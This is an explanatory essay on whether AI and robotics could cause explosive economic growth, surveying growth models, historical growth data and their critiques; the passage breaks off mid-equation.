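# Superintelligence, robotics and explosive economic growth

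## What is claimed, and the economics needed to follow it

Explosive economic growth usually means growth of world output above 30% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, estimates that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so explosive growth would be roughly ten times as fast. Several economists and AI researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) could bring it about, because if machines could do every job, more workers could be built instead of having to be born, raised and trained.

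The argument begins with AI taking over all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do at a desk, from bookkeeping to chip design. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a stricter definition of superintelligence, comparing AI with large organisations of people. In the next step, robots under AI control take over physical work, such as digging, wiring, lifting patients and repairing other robots. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, combines the two steps in a "what if" where machines can perform every task a human can, a condition economists call full automation.

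Under full automation, workers are products, and the economy can spend its output on making more of them. Suppose one robot, together with the computing that runs it, earns enough in a year to pay for half of another robot. If owners reinvested all of these earnings, their stock of robots would grow by 50% a year. If they reinvested only half, and 5% of the robots wore out each year, the stock would still grow by 20%. That is fast but below the 30% threshold, so the cost of building a machine worker matters a great deal.

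That arithmetic involves no invention. If the machines also do research, Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a wider loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output leads to more AI systems, and more AI systems lead to more ideas. Superintelligence would presumably speed this up, but the basic claim does not require machines that are smarter than every human. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the growth models, ask only whether capital becomes a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

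### Output, inputs and shares

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. Real GDP removes the effect of rising prices, so it goes up only when the country produces more or better things. World output, or gross world product, is the sum of all countries' GDP.

A growth rate is easier to grasp as a doubling time, which equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g) for a yearly growth rate g. Output doubles in 35 years at 2% a year, 23 years at 3%, about two years and eight months at 30%, and one year at 100%. The total increase also depends on how long the growth lasts, so a forecast of 30% growth is incomplete without a duration. Three years of 30% growth would slightly more than double the world economy. Twenty-five years of it would multiply output by about 700, while 2% growth over the same period would increase output by 64%.

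Total output and output per person can grow at different rates. Jones notes that US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and Davidson gives about the same figure for GDP per person in the most advanced economies since 1900. World output has grown faster, partly because the population has grown. Robots do not count as people, so nearly all of the extra growth in the scenario would be growth in output per person.

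Growth models explain output by the inputs used to produce it. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment, labour is human work, and technology is the knowledge of how to combine them. A production function is the formula that relates amounts of these inputs to the amount of output. In ordinary models, investment alone cannot keep growth going. Davidson explains that if you keep adding machines to a fixed workforce, eventually all the workers are busy running the ones they already have. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

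How quickly the returns diminish depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. In a simplified version of a standard formula that Trammell and Korinek use, output is Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is capital, L is labour, and ρ = (ε − 1)/ε, with ε the elasticity. In the table, labour stays at one unit while capital rises from 1 to 10 to 100.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output, K = 1 | Output, K = 10 | Output, K = 100 | Labour share at K = 100 |
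|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 99% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 9% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | 1% |

If the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.5, adding machines can never quite double output, because every job still needs some human work and the supply of that work is fixed. If the elasticity is one or higher, output has no such limit. Trammell and Korinek, citing a 2022 survey of the estimates, take today's elasticity to be no higher than one. The claim about AI therefore amounts to saying that the elasticity will change. Past investment in machines is a poor guide to whether it will, since nearly all of those machines needed people to run them.

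The last column gives the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work. The figures assume competitive markets, in which each unit of an input earns what an extra unit would add to output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set the labour share at 70%, a conventional value, in one of the models in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. The labour share and the growth rate of output per person have both stayed roughly constant over the long run. Economists call these regularities the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor. In most models of full automation, neither stays constant, and the labour share falls towards zero.

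Labour's income can rise even as its share of output falls. With an elasticity of 2, labour's share in the table falls from 50% to 9%, but its income rises from 0.5 to about 2.75 because total output is 30 times as large. With perfect substitutes, its income stays at 0.5.

### Explosive, accelerating, hyperbolic

Writers use "explosive growth" to mean two different things. Davidson means growth above 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu add a stricter condition that inflation-adjusted world output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a 40% rebound after a disaster that halved output would not count. But in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use "explosive" for superexponential growth, in which the yearly growth rate keeps rising.

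Neither property implies the other. Steady growth of 35% a year passes the 30% test without speeding up, while growth that rose from 2% to 2.1% to 2.2% would be superexponential but still far below 30%. Readers of a result from Davidson and colleagues about when growth turns explosive therefore need to check both how fast the economy is growing and whether its growth rate is rising. "Accelerating growth" is the plainer name for a rising growth rate, and using it reserves "explosive" for the 30% threshold.

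Hyperbolic growth accelerates so sharply that it would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing stopped it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the usual equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the capability of an AI system, k is a constant and r governs how strongly capability feeds back into its own improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same form for economic output. Growth is exponential when r equals 1, with every doubling taking the same time, and hyperbolic when r is above 1, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5, and the whole infinite series of doublings would be over after 40 years.

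Ord points out that a quantity can accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any finite date. If dA/dt equals A log A, for example, the growth rate rises without limit, but A stays finite. The usual equation excludes this possibility because it makes dA/dt proportional to a simple power of A, so any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic.

Ord thinks an equation that ends in infinity should not be rejected for that reason alone, and is unsure whether anyone in the field believes the infinity would really arrive. Exponential growth also continues forever on paper, and biologists still use it to describe the early growth of a bacterial colony. A hyperbola might describe a few years of AI progress well and then fail as some limit came near. The effect on the economy depends on how many doublings happen before then, which cannot be worked out from the equation alone.

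### What it means for GDP to depend on AI

People who expect explosive growth often add that almost all of GDP would come to depend on AI. That can mean at least three things, and measuring each can give very different results for the same economy. The distinction between them is a working one, not standard economics.

- **Income share:** the part of national income that goes to the owners of AI systems and robots.
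- **Task share:** the part of the tasks in production that AI and robots perform. The figure depends on how one cuts jobs up into tasks, and on whether a task counts once or by the hours it used to take.
- **Loss without AI:** the part of output that would disappear if AI and the robots it runs stopped working. This depends on the time allowed for adjustment, because in a day people can replace very little and in ten years they could rebuild a lot.

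An input can take a small share of spending even when much of a country's output depends on it. Rich countries spend only a few per cent of GDP on electricity, and Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources as a whole below 5%. Yet a country that lost its electricity would within days lose its water pumps, refrigeration, card payments and most of its factories, and with them far more than a few per cent of its output. The price of a kilowatt-hour reflects what one more is worth to a buyer who already has plenty, not what that buyer would pay to avoid having none.

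The top row of the table has the same structure. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a hundred units of capital, capital earns 1% of income, but output would be zero without it. Similarly, if machine thinking became very cheap while a few human tasks stayed essential, AI might perform 95% of all tasks and earn a small fraction of national income, even though the economy would stop functioning without it. AI's income share would then greatly understate its importance.

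Under full automation the three measures converge again. Machines do nearly everything, and their owners collect nearly all the income apart from rent on land and other scarce resources. If the machines stopped, people could eventually produce as much as they did before automation, but that would be a very small fraction of what the automated economy had produced. A small income share for AI today is therefore weak evidence of either high or low dependence on it.

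### Where the idea came from

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made a version of the claim in 1960. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes his forecast that in much less than twenty-five years there would be the technical means of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations". Simon expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but thought machines that could match human eyes, hands and legs were much further off. His dates were badly wrong, but his prediction that problem-solving would come first looks better, since Langlois, writing four decades later, found machines still far from human perception and movement.

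Simon also distinguished the ability to automate work from the decision to do so. He argued that if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, an employer should move people from bookkeeping to stenography, even though computers are faster at both. This is the principle of comparative advantage. It explains why people can still have work when machines are better at everything, but it does not guarantee that the work pays well.

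Simon's forecast was about machines replacing workers. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good added the idea that machines could improve machines. In the passage Ord quotes, Good argues that an "ultraintelligent machine" would surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design even better ones, which he called an "intelligence explosion". As Ord reads him, Good assumes that this step can be repeated, with each machine building a better successor. Neither man's argument, as Langlois and Ord quote them, includes a growth rate for the economy. Later work did, such as Robin Hanson's in 2001, which Erdil and Besiroglu credit with an early estimate of growth after machine intelligence.

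### How much of the premise holds in late 2026

AI has become much better at cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in one batch, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel that AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for. Many of these reports come from the companies that built the systems, and some of the mathematics consists of candidate results. Even allowing for that, the list describes work that until recently took skilled people months or was beyond them.

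It does not describe all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues accept that many cognitive tasks may still need people, and they say the automation of AI research "has only just begun". Jones gives the older example of computers, which invert matrices very quickly but still need a human to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Cost is a separate condition, since a machine will not replace workers if it costs more than their wages. Today's best systems can do some difficult tasks only at great expense. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. If they are right, cost will delay the replacement of desk work by years rather than decades.

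The physical half of the premise is much further from being met. Trammell and Korinek describe progress in robotics as slower than progress in cognitive tasks, and Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts about general-purpose robots out of their report. People still do much of the work of building data centres, running mines and repairing machines, so machine workers cannot yet produce more machine workers without human labour. In Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Ege Erdil, co-author of the review of explosive growth, says that automating every job a person can do remotely would raise output significantly but probably would not cause explosive growth on its own, because most jobs cannot be done that way.

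## What ten thousand years of growth suggest

For most of history, higher output led to more workers, because a bigger harvest kept more people alive. Some economists think this made growth speed up for thousands of years. They think robots could make it speed up again, although no economy has yet run on workers that it manufactures.

Growth in world output has sped up over the long run. In the estimates Davidson uses, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the next about 500, so a simple extrapolation would put growth at 30% within decades. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth rates span five orders of magnitude and rise roughly in line with the size of the world economy.

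By contrast, income per person in the richest countries has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years and shows no sign of speeding up. If growth continues at that rate, people in those countries will be about four times as rich in 2100 as they are now.

The two patterns describe different quantities. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so growth in world output was mostly growth in population. The 2% figure is the growth rate of income per head in a few countries after that had changed. Reconciling the patterns requires explaining why extra output used to lead to population growth and why it stopped doing so.

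### More food, more people, more ideas

The usual explanation starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second farm needs its own plough, but it can copy the first farm's crop rotation. Roodman (2020), in an essay for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Davidson also worked, gives an example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills builds a second copy of the economy, and doubling technology makes both copies twice as productive, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36.

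So output grows fourfold in one generation and ninefold in the next. Had technology stood still, output would only have doubled each time.

This feedback loop works only if extra output leads to more of every input, including labour. It did so while hunger limited population, because more food allowed more people to live. But from about 1880 people in developed countries had fewer children as they became richer, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output then made people wealthier and better educated instead of more numerous, and growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. Davidson argues that robots would restore the loop whatever the birth rate.

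This explanation is attractive because one mechanism accounts for both patterns, but it would be easy to make up after seeing the data. Kremer (1993) tried to test it in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are. Technology A then grows at the rate g·p, where p is population and g is research productivity per person. He also assumes that population rises until income falls back to a fixed subsistence level. With land fixed, output is A·p^α and income per person is A·p^(α−1), so for income to stay constant population must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Combining the two assumptions gives

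growth rate of population = [g/(1−α)] · p

If a population is twice as large, it should grow twice as fast.

Kremer compared this with estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. Dropping everything before 200 BCE barely changed the slope. The relationship no longer holds. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half, while Kremer's line would give about 4% for today's eight billion people. In a fuller version of his model, population growth eventually slows because technology grows faster than population, which raises incomes, and richer people have fewer children.

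His other test uses geography. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and in 1500 the regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by land area exactly. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island came last, since everyone there had died. Kremer puts the odds of this ranking arising by chance at 1 in 120.

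The test is clever, but five regions provide only limited evidence. Davidson points out that Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate, which could have put it ahead regardless of its population. The model also fits the regions' ranking better than their population densities. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer has to set g/(1−α) about six times as high as his own regressions imply, and the model still predicts only 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimated 0.36.

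### The arithmetic of infinity

Kremer's equation belongs to a family that one can write for output as

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with the exponent r written as 1 + b, so growth is exponential when b is zero. The growth rate at any moment is aY^b. If b is positive and growth starts at a rate g₀, the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ · (1 − b·g₀·t)^(−1/b)

The bracket shrinks to zero, and output becomes infinite, after 1/(b·g₀) years. With initial growth of 3% a year and b = 0.5, that is 1/0.015, or about 67 years. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8.

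| b | Years until growth reaches 30% | Output by then, as a multiple of today's | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 10 billion | 333 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 100 | 67 |
| 0.55 | 55 | 66 | 61 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 33 |

Output cannot be infinite, so the equation must stop holding somewhere before the last column. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve stopped fitting because people chose to have fewer children, long before the planet ran out of room.

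Other things could end the acceleration. Roodman notes that the equation assumes innovations spread round the world instantly, whereas real ones take years to adopt, and that such delays are enough to keep output from becoming infinite. In one of his simulations, a fast-growing economy uses up its natural resources and output collapses. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) dates the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years, and interprets it as the sign of an abrupt change of regime.

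The middle columns of the table matter more for explosive growth than the last one. With b = 0.5, growth reaches 30% a year once the economy is a hundred times its present size. A forecaster who relies on the curve needs it to hold only over that hundredfold expansion.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Roodman fitted a version of this equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Earlier work had mostly drawn a curve through the data and treated deviations from it as noise. He instead let random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, affect all later growth. He hoped this would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but in the fitted model the chance of never reaching it is 1 in 10^69. His estimate of b is about 0.55, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. Davidson reports that the same model gives 2043 as the median first year of growth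 above 30%, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

Most of the historical data lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulations, which is a good fit. But he also ran a harder test, fitting the model only to data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four observations since 1990 were low. Growth was faster than the model predicted in the nineteenth century and slower in the recent past, whereas the errors would be scattered at random if the model were right.

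Recent growth has been slower than the formula above implies. With b at 0.55 and output becoming infinite in 2047, growth should have been about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is an average of 3.7% a year.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) replaces the smooth curve with separate periods of steady exponential growth. He used a series of world output that the economic historian Brad DeLong had built from population estimates, relying on the fact that income per person was nearly constant for most of history. Hanson extended the series back to two million BCE with genetic evidence about early human numbers. His preferred model has three periods. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry once industry has fully taken over. The model's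 average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola, though some of that advantage comes from having more parameters to adjust.

Each of Hanson's growth modes is well over a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next jump is similar, output will double every one to two weeks, but this forecast rests on very few cases. When Hanson fits four plain exponentials to the same data, with almost the same accuracy, the next doubling time could be from under three weeks to four years. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, which would not count as explosive. The date of the next jump is just as uncertain. His preferred model gives 1976, 1996 and 2072 as possible dates, and the first two had already passed when he wrote.

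Like the smooth curve, which was fitted to much the same history, Hanson's model predicts much faster growth than the world economy has today. It puts the midpoint of the shift from farming to industry at 2020, when growth should be halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year.

### How far to trust the record

Much of the ancient data is guesswork. Hanson, in *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the data on early eras "pretty poor", and Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones wrote of the early figures in their historical atlas of population that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer and DeLong both rely on that atlas, Hanson relies on it through DeLong, and Roodman's series starts from the same four million people in 10,000 BCE. The three results are therefore much less independent than they look.

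Kremer has a partial defence, because random errors in the population estimates work against his hypothesis. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow more quickly than they did.

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* is the most thorough critique. Garfinkel tests the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to output from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and doubts that the data can support it. In his regression on population estimates up to 1700, the estimate of b ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, so he could not reject plain exponential growth. He adds that the data are too poor to establish exponential growth either.

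The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, offered a simpler check. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. In Kremer's figures, population grew from 4 million to 170 million over that earlier period, or about 42-fold, so growth must have sped up well before industrialization. Christiano also notes that if the estimate for the year 1 is badly wrong and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about hundredfold growth, and most of the evidence for acceleration disappears.

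Roodman objected that Garfinkel was testing the wrong condition. Kremer's claim requires b to be about 1, but growth accelerates to a singularity whenever b is above zero.

The Industrial Revolution raises a different problem because its causes may not recur. Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing in a country that also had unusually cheap coal. Maize and potatoes from the Americas separately increased the population. On this view, the Industrial Revolution arose from particular circumstances in one place and then spread, and a curve running from the Stone Age to the steam engine connects unrelated events. Christiano replied that if seven or eight separate causes produced the change, somebody has to explain why they all occurred together. Garfinkel thinks they did, over a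 few centuries, and that some probably caused others, but he concedes that the existing accounts leave something unexplained.

I doubt the available evidence can settle this for either side. Even if Garfinkel is right, that wouldn't rule out another acceleration. Holden Karnofsky observes in *A note on historical economic growth* that if modern growth is a new mode, we can still ask whether a faster one might follow.

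The long period of steady growth is the best evidence against extending the curve, because it is recent and comes from good data. Davidson answers that growth stopped accelerating because, after the demographic transition, extra output no longer produced extra people. A rival explanation is that new ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. He considers this less likely because, in the growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating if extra output had kept producing extra people, even with ideas as hard to find as they have been. His argument is reasonable, though it relies on models from the same family as the theory in dispute.

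If Davidson is right, 2047 is not a usable forecast, because it comes from extending the loop through 140 years in which it was broken. A new date would depend on when machines can replace workers and how quickly factories can build those machines. The historical data contain neither number, because the speed of the old loop depended on human births.

### Davidson's estimate

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth follows if it does. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow, because he thinks a growing number of researchers has sustained modern growth and population growth is fading.

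The experts in the survey Davidson consulted were far more confident that growth would not rise dramatically. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. Davidson replies that they saw data only from 1900 onwards, and that the survey questions did not cover explosive growth or mention AI.

Christiano also gives some weight to ignorance. Growth has increased greatly before, nobody is sure why, and he thinks 120 steady years are too few to rule out another increase. That seems right, but it seems a weak reason to expect one. An open-minded reader of the historical record would conclude something like Christiano's "maybe, maybe not".

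The first of Davidson's two figures is now more out of date than the second. He chose it in 2021, partly from surveys and forecasts that put human-level AI decades away, and AI has since taken on cognitive work that seemed remote then. For someone who now considers the necessary AI, robots included, 90% likely by 2100, the same calculation gives a probability of explosive growth above 30%. The result then depends almost entirely on the second figure, one in three, which Davidson bases mainly on what growth models predict when machines replace labour.

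## Growth when machines can do all the work

Most growth models descend from one that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. Output depends on capital and labour, people save a fixed share s of it and turn the savings into new capital, and a share d of existing capital wears out each year. If Y is output and K is capital, then

yearly change in K = sY − dK

Suppose output is K^(1/3) · L^(2/3), so that labour earns two-thirds of income. Labour stays at one unit, people save 20% of their income, and 5% of capital wears out. With one unit of capital, the economy produces 1, invests 0.2 and loses 0.05, so its capital grows. With eight units it produces only 2, and the 0.4 it invests just covers the 0.4 that wears out, so growth stops. If people saved 50%, capital would climb to about 32 units and output to about 3.2 before growth stopped again. Sustained growth therefore requires better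 technology, because higher saving only raises output to a new limit.

Robots that could do any job would change this, because whoever built a new factory could build its staff too. Doubling the capital stock, robots included, would double output, so Y = AK, where A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Putting AK in place of Y and dividing by K gives

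growth rate = sA − d

With 5% depreciation, the formula gives these growth rates:

| Output per unit of capital, A | Saving 20% | Saving 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| 1 | 15% | 45% |

Full automation does not guarantee explosive growth. Growth no longer slows to zero in any of these cases, but it is explosive in only one. If A is 1/3, even an economy that saved all its output would grow by only 28% a year.

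For comparison, US output is about $29 trillion a year and Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion, a ratio of output to capital of about 0.4. But 165 million workers help produce that output, so the ratio doesn't show what the machines could do alone. Robots that were cheap and worked day and night might produce much more per dollar of capital.

Growth accelerates if A rises. If people save 20% and A starts at 1 and improves by 5% a year, growth starts at 15% and passes 30% in the twelfth year. People might save less as they got richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. Saving might even rise, since people who live off capital tend to save more than people who live off wages.

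### When it pays to build a worker

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) models how an economy might get to this point. Computers are expensive at first, so they do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. They mostly make human work more valuable, and wages rise. Eventually they do most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices. Erdil and Besiroglu report that growth in the model rises from 4.3% to around 40% a year, using parameters they consider conservative. The 40% is close to the rate at which Hanson assumed computing capacity would improve, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. Hanson had already concluded in a first version, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), that growth could rise tenfold or more.

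Trammell and Korinek use a small model inspired by Hanson's to show when the switch would happen. An investor can buy either equipment that helps people work or a robot that replaces a person. When people have little equipment, buying more of it earns the higher return. As equipment accumulates, each extra piece adds less to output and wages rise, until the robot becomes the better investment. If capital earns a third of income, this happens once equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot.

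Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply about $424,000 of capital per US worker. In this model, a machine that could do any job and lasted as long as other equipment would therefore be worth building if it cost less than about $850,000. Investors don't build such machines because nobody yet knows how. Once somebody does, rising wages will eventually make the machine profitable even if its price never falls.

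### How closely machines must replace people

Explosive growth does not require machines to be perfect replacements for workers. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus described a "supply-side singularity" that rests on weaker conditions. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) summarises these as an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, and capital productivity that grows at a steady exponential rate.

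An elasticity above one matters because it stops output per unit of capital from falling to zero. With an elasticity of 2 and one unit of labour, output per unit of capital is 0.43 when there are ten units of capital and 0.30 when there are a hundred, and it never drops below 0.25. With an elasticity of one, it keeps falling towards zero, as in Solow's model. By itself, a floor of 0.25 gives zero growth at 20% saving and 5% depreciation. But if capital also becomes more productive every year, the floor keeps rising, and growth eventually passes any threshold.

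Today's elasticity of substitution is still too low for explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek report that Nordhaus found no upward trend in growth either, and that extending his tests to 2025 gave the same result.

The history of automation is also hard to reconcile with these models. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, discuss a model by Joseph Zeira in which output per person grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is capital's share of income. Each newly automated task raises α. If technology improves by 1.33% a year, growth is 2% when α is a third and 2.7% when α is a half. Automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, so the model implies that capital's share and the growth rate should both have risen. Instead, both have been roughly stable over the long run, as the Kaldor facts describe. A common explanation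 is that the tasks machines cannot do take a growing share of spending. That would also explain why automating the last of these tasks might have a much larger effect than automating earlier tasks did.

Trammell and Korinek work out what happens for different degrees of substitution, assuming that inventors concentrate on improving machines once machines drive growth.

| What machines can replace | Output growth | Labour share | Wages |
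|---|---|---|---|
| People in all production, imperfectly | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Rise rapidly |
| People in all production, perfectly | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| People in making machines, but only partly in making consumer goods | Keeps accelerating | Can stay constant | Rise rapidly |
| People imperfectly, with a fixed supply of land | Faster but steady | Falls to zero | Rise or fall |
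| People perfectly, with a fixed supply of land | Faster but steady | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

The third row describes an economy where robots build robots without people, but workers still help produce consumer goods. If capital's share in consumer goods is a third and the stock of machines grows by 45% a year, consumption grows by about 13% a year. Labour still receives two-thirds of the income from consumer goods. This requires an elasticity of exactly one in consumer-goods production, so Trammell and Korinek treat it as a special case.

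"Land" in the last two rows means any natural resource that people cannot make more of. If 5% of income went to land and the rest to machines, α in Zeira's formula would be 0.95, and technology improving by 1.33% a year would produce growth of about 27%, which is more than ten times the present rate but slightly short of explosive.

### Increasing returns

These results depend on the assumed rate of technological progress. In Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument for explosive growth, the economy can use its own output to improve technology. They write output as Y = T · K^β, where T is technology, K is capital (which now includes machine workers), and β measures how much output rises with capital. If one can copy every factory along with its staff, β is 1 and doubling K doubles Y.

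An economy with twice the output can also do twice as much research. Based on estimates for the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. Doubling everything then multiplies output by about 2.5, which leaves more than twice as much to invest in the next round. Growth is therefore hyperbolic whenever β + 0.32 is greater than 1, or β is above 0.68. With natural resources earning 5% of income, β would be about 0.95, well above this threshold.

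This is the best theoretical argument for accelerating growth, because it holds even if new ideas keep getting harder to find. But it requires machines to do research as well as production, and the 0.32 comes from research done by people. It also doesn't establish how soon growth would reach 30%, because an economy just over the threshold could accelerate for centuries first.

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore add a calculation without technological progress, in which the economy grows only by building more AI workers and the capital they use. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They estimate the cost at $15,000, based on the price of chips and a guess at how much computing the human brain does. At that cost, saving 20% of output is enough for growth to exceed 30% a year.

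That figure covers computing and electricity but not a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost about $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one at that price, the economy would have to save about 83% of its output to grow by 30% a year. Explosive growth also looks unlikely at the chip prices they used if the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume. They expect both chips and robots to get cheaper, and they may be right, but the calculation shows how much explosive growth depends on the price of hardware.

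Counting AI systems as extra workers raises a difficulty about demand. Doubling the human population would roughly double output, but the new people would consume half of it. If the extra workers were AI systems, the same number of people would have to find uses for far more goods each. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that bringing everyone up to the living standards of the richest would raise output by orders of magnitude, even without new products.

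### Learning from work already done

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, accelerating growth comes instead from the data that AI systems learn from. Much of the most useful data is a by-product of work, such as call transcripts or legal files. In the model, each task produces data that makes machines better at that task, so workers train the machines that firms replace them with once machines are cheaper.

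If the stock of capital is fixed, automation is slow. The share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time, so if it halved in the first ten years, the next halving might take another ten, the one after that twenty, and so on. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but so badly that they are more productive on other tasks.

The result changes once the economy can build more machines. More output creates more data, which raises the output of each machine, and the extra output pays for more machines. Output per unit of capital then rises as a power of output, so growth follows the same hyperbolic equation that Roodman fitted to world history. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output becomes unbounded at a finite date even if data has steeply diminishing returns and tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Nordhaus had to assume an elasticity of substitution above one from the start,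 whereas in this model machines gradually replace people in every task.

The proof assumes that data never goes out of date and that machines keep improving, however slowly, as data accumulates. If more data eventually stopped helping, A would stop rising and growth would settle at sA − d. Farboodi and colleagues do not estimate when the explosion would happen, so their result shows that slow automation is compatible with an eventual explosion, but not that either will happen.

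### An economy that runs on computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the long-run outcome of such an economy. He assumes that AGI exists, meaning that a finite amount of computing can do any job, and that computing power grows without limit. For physical jobs, "computing" includes the energy and machinery needed. Automating a job may still be wasteful, because the same computing could do something more valuable.

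He divides work into two kinds. Essential work, which he calls bottleneck work, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work can stay at its present level while everything else grows, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests that this kind includes the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

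Restrepo proves that machines eventually take part in all essential work. If people kept some essential jobs to themselves, as comparative advantage might seem to suggest, the work done by machines would keep growing while the work done by people stood still. At some point, moving computing power into the people's jobs would add more to output than using it in the machines' jobs. People may still work alongside machines in essential jobs, and some supplementary jobs may stay entirely human.

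Once machines can expand every essential job, output becomes

Y = A · (Q + H) + N

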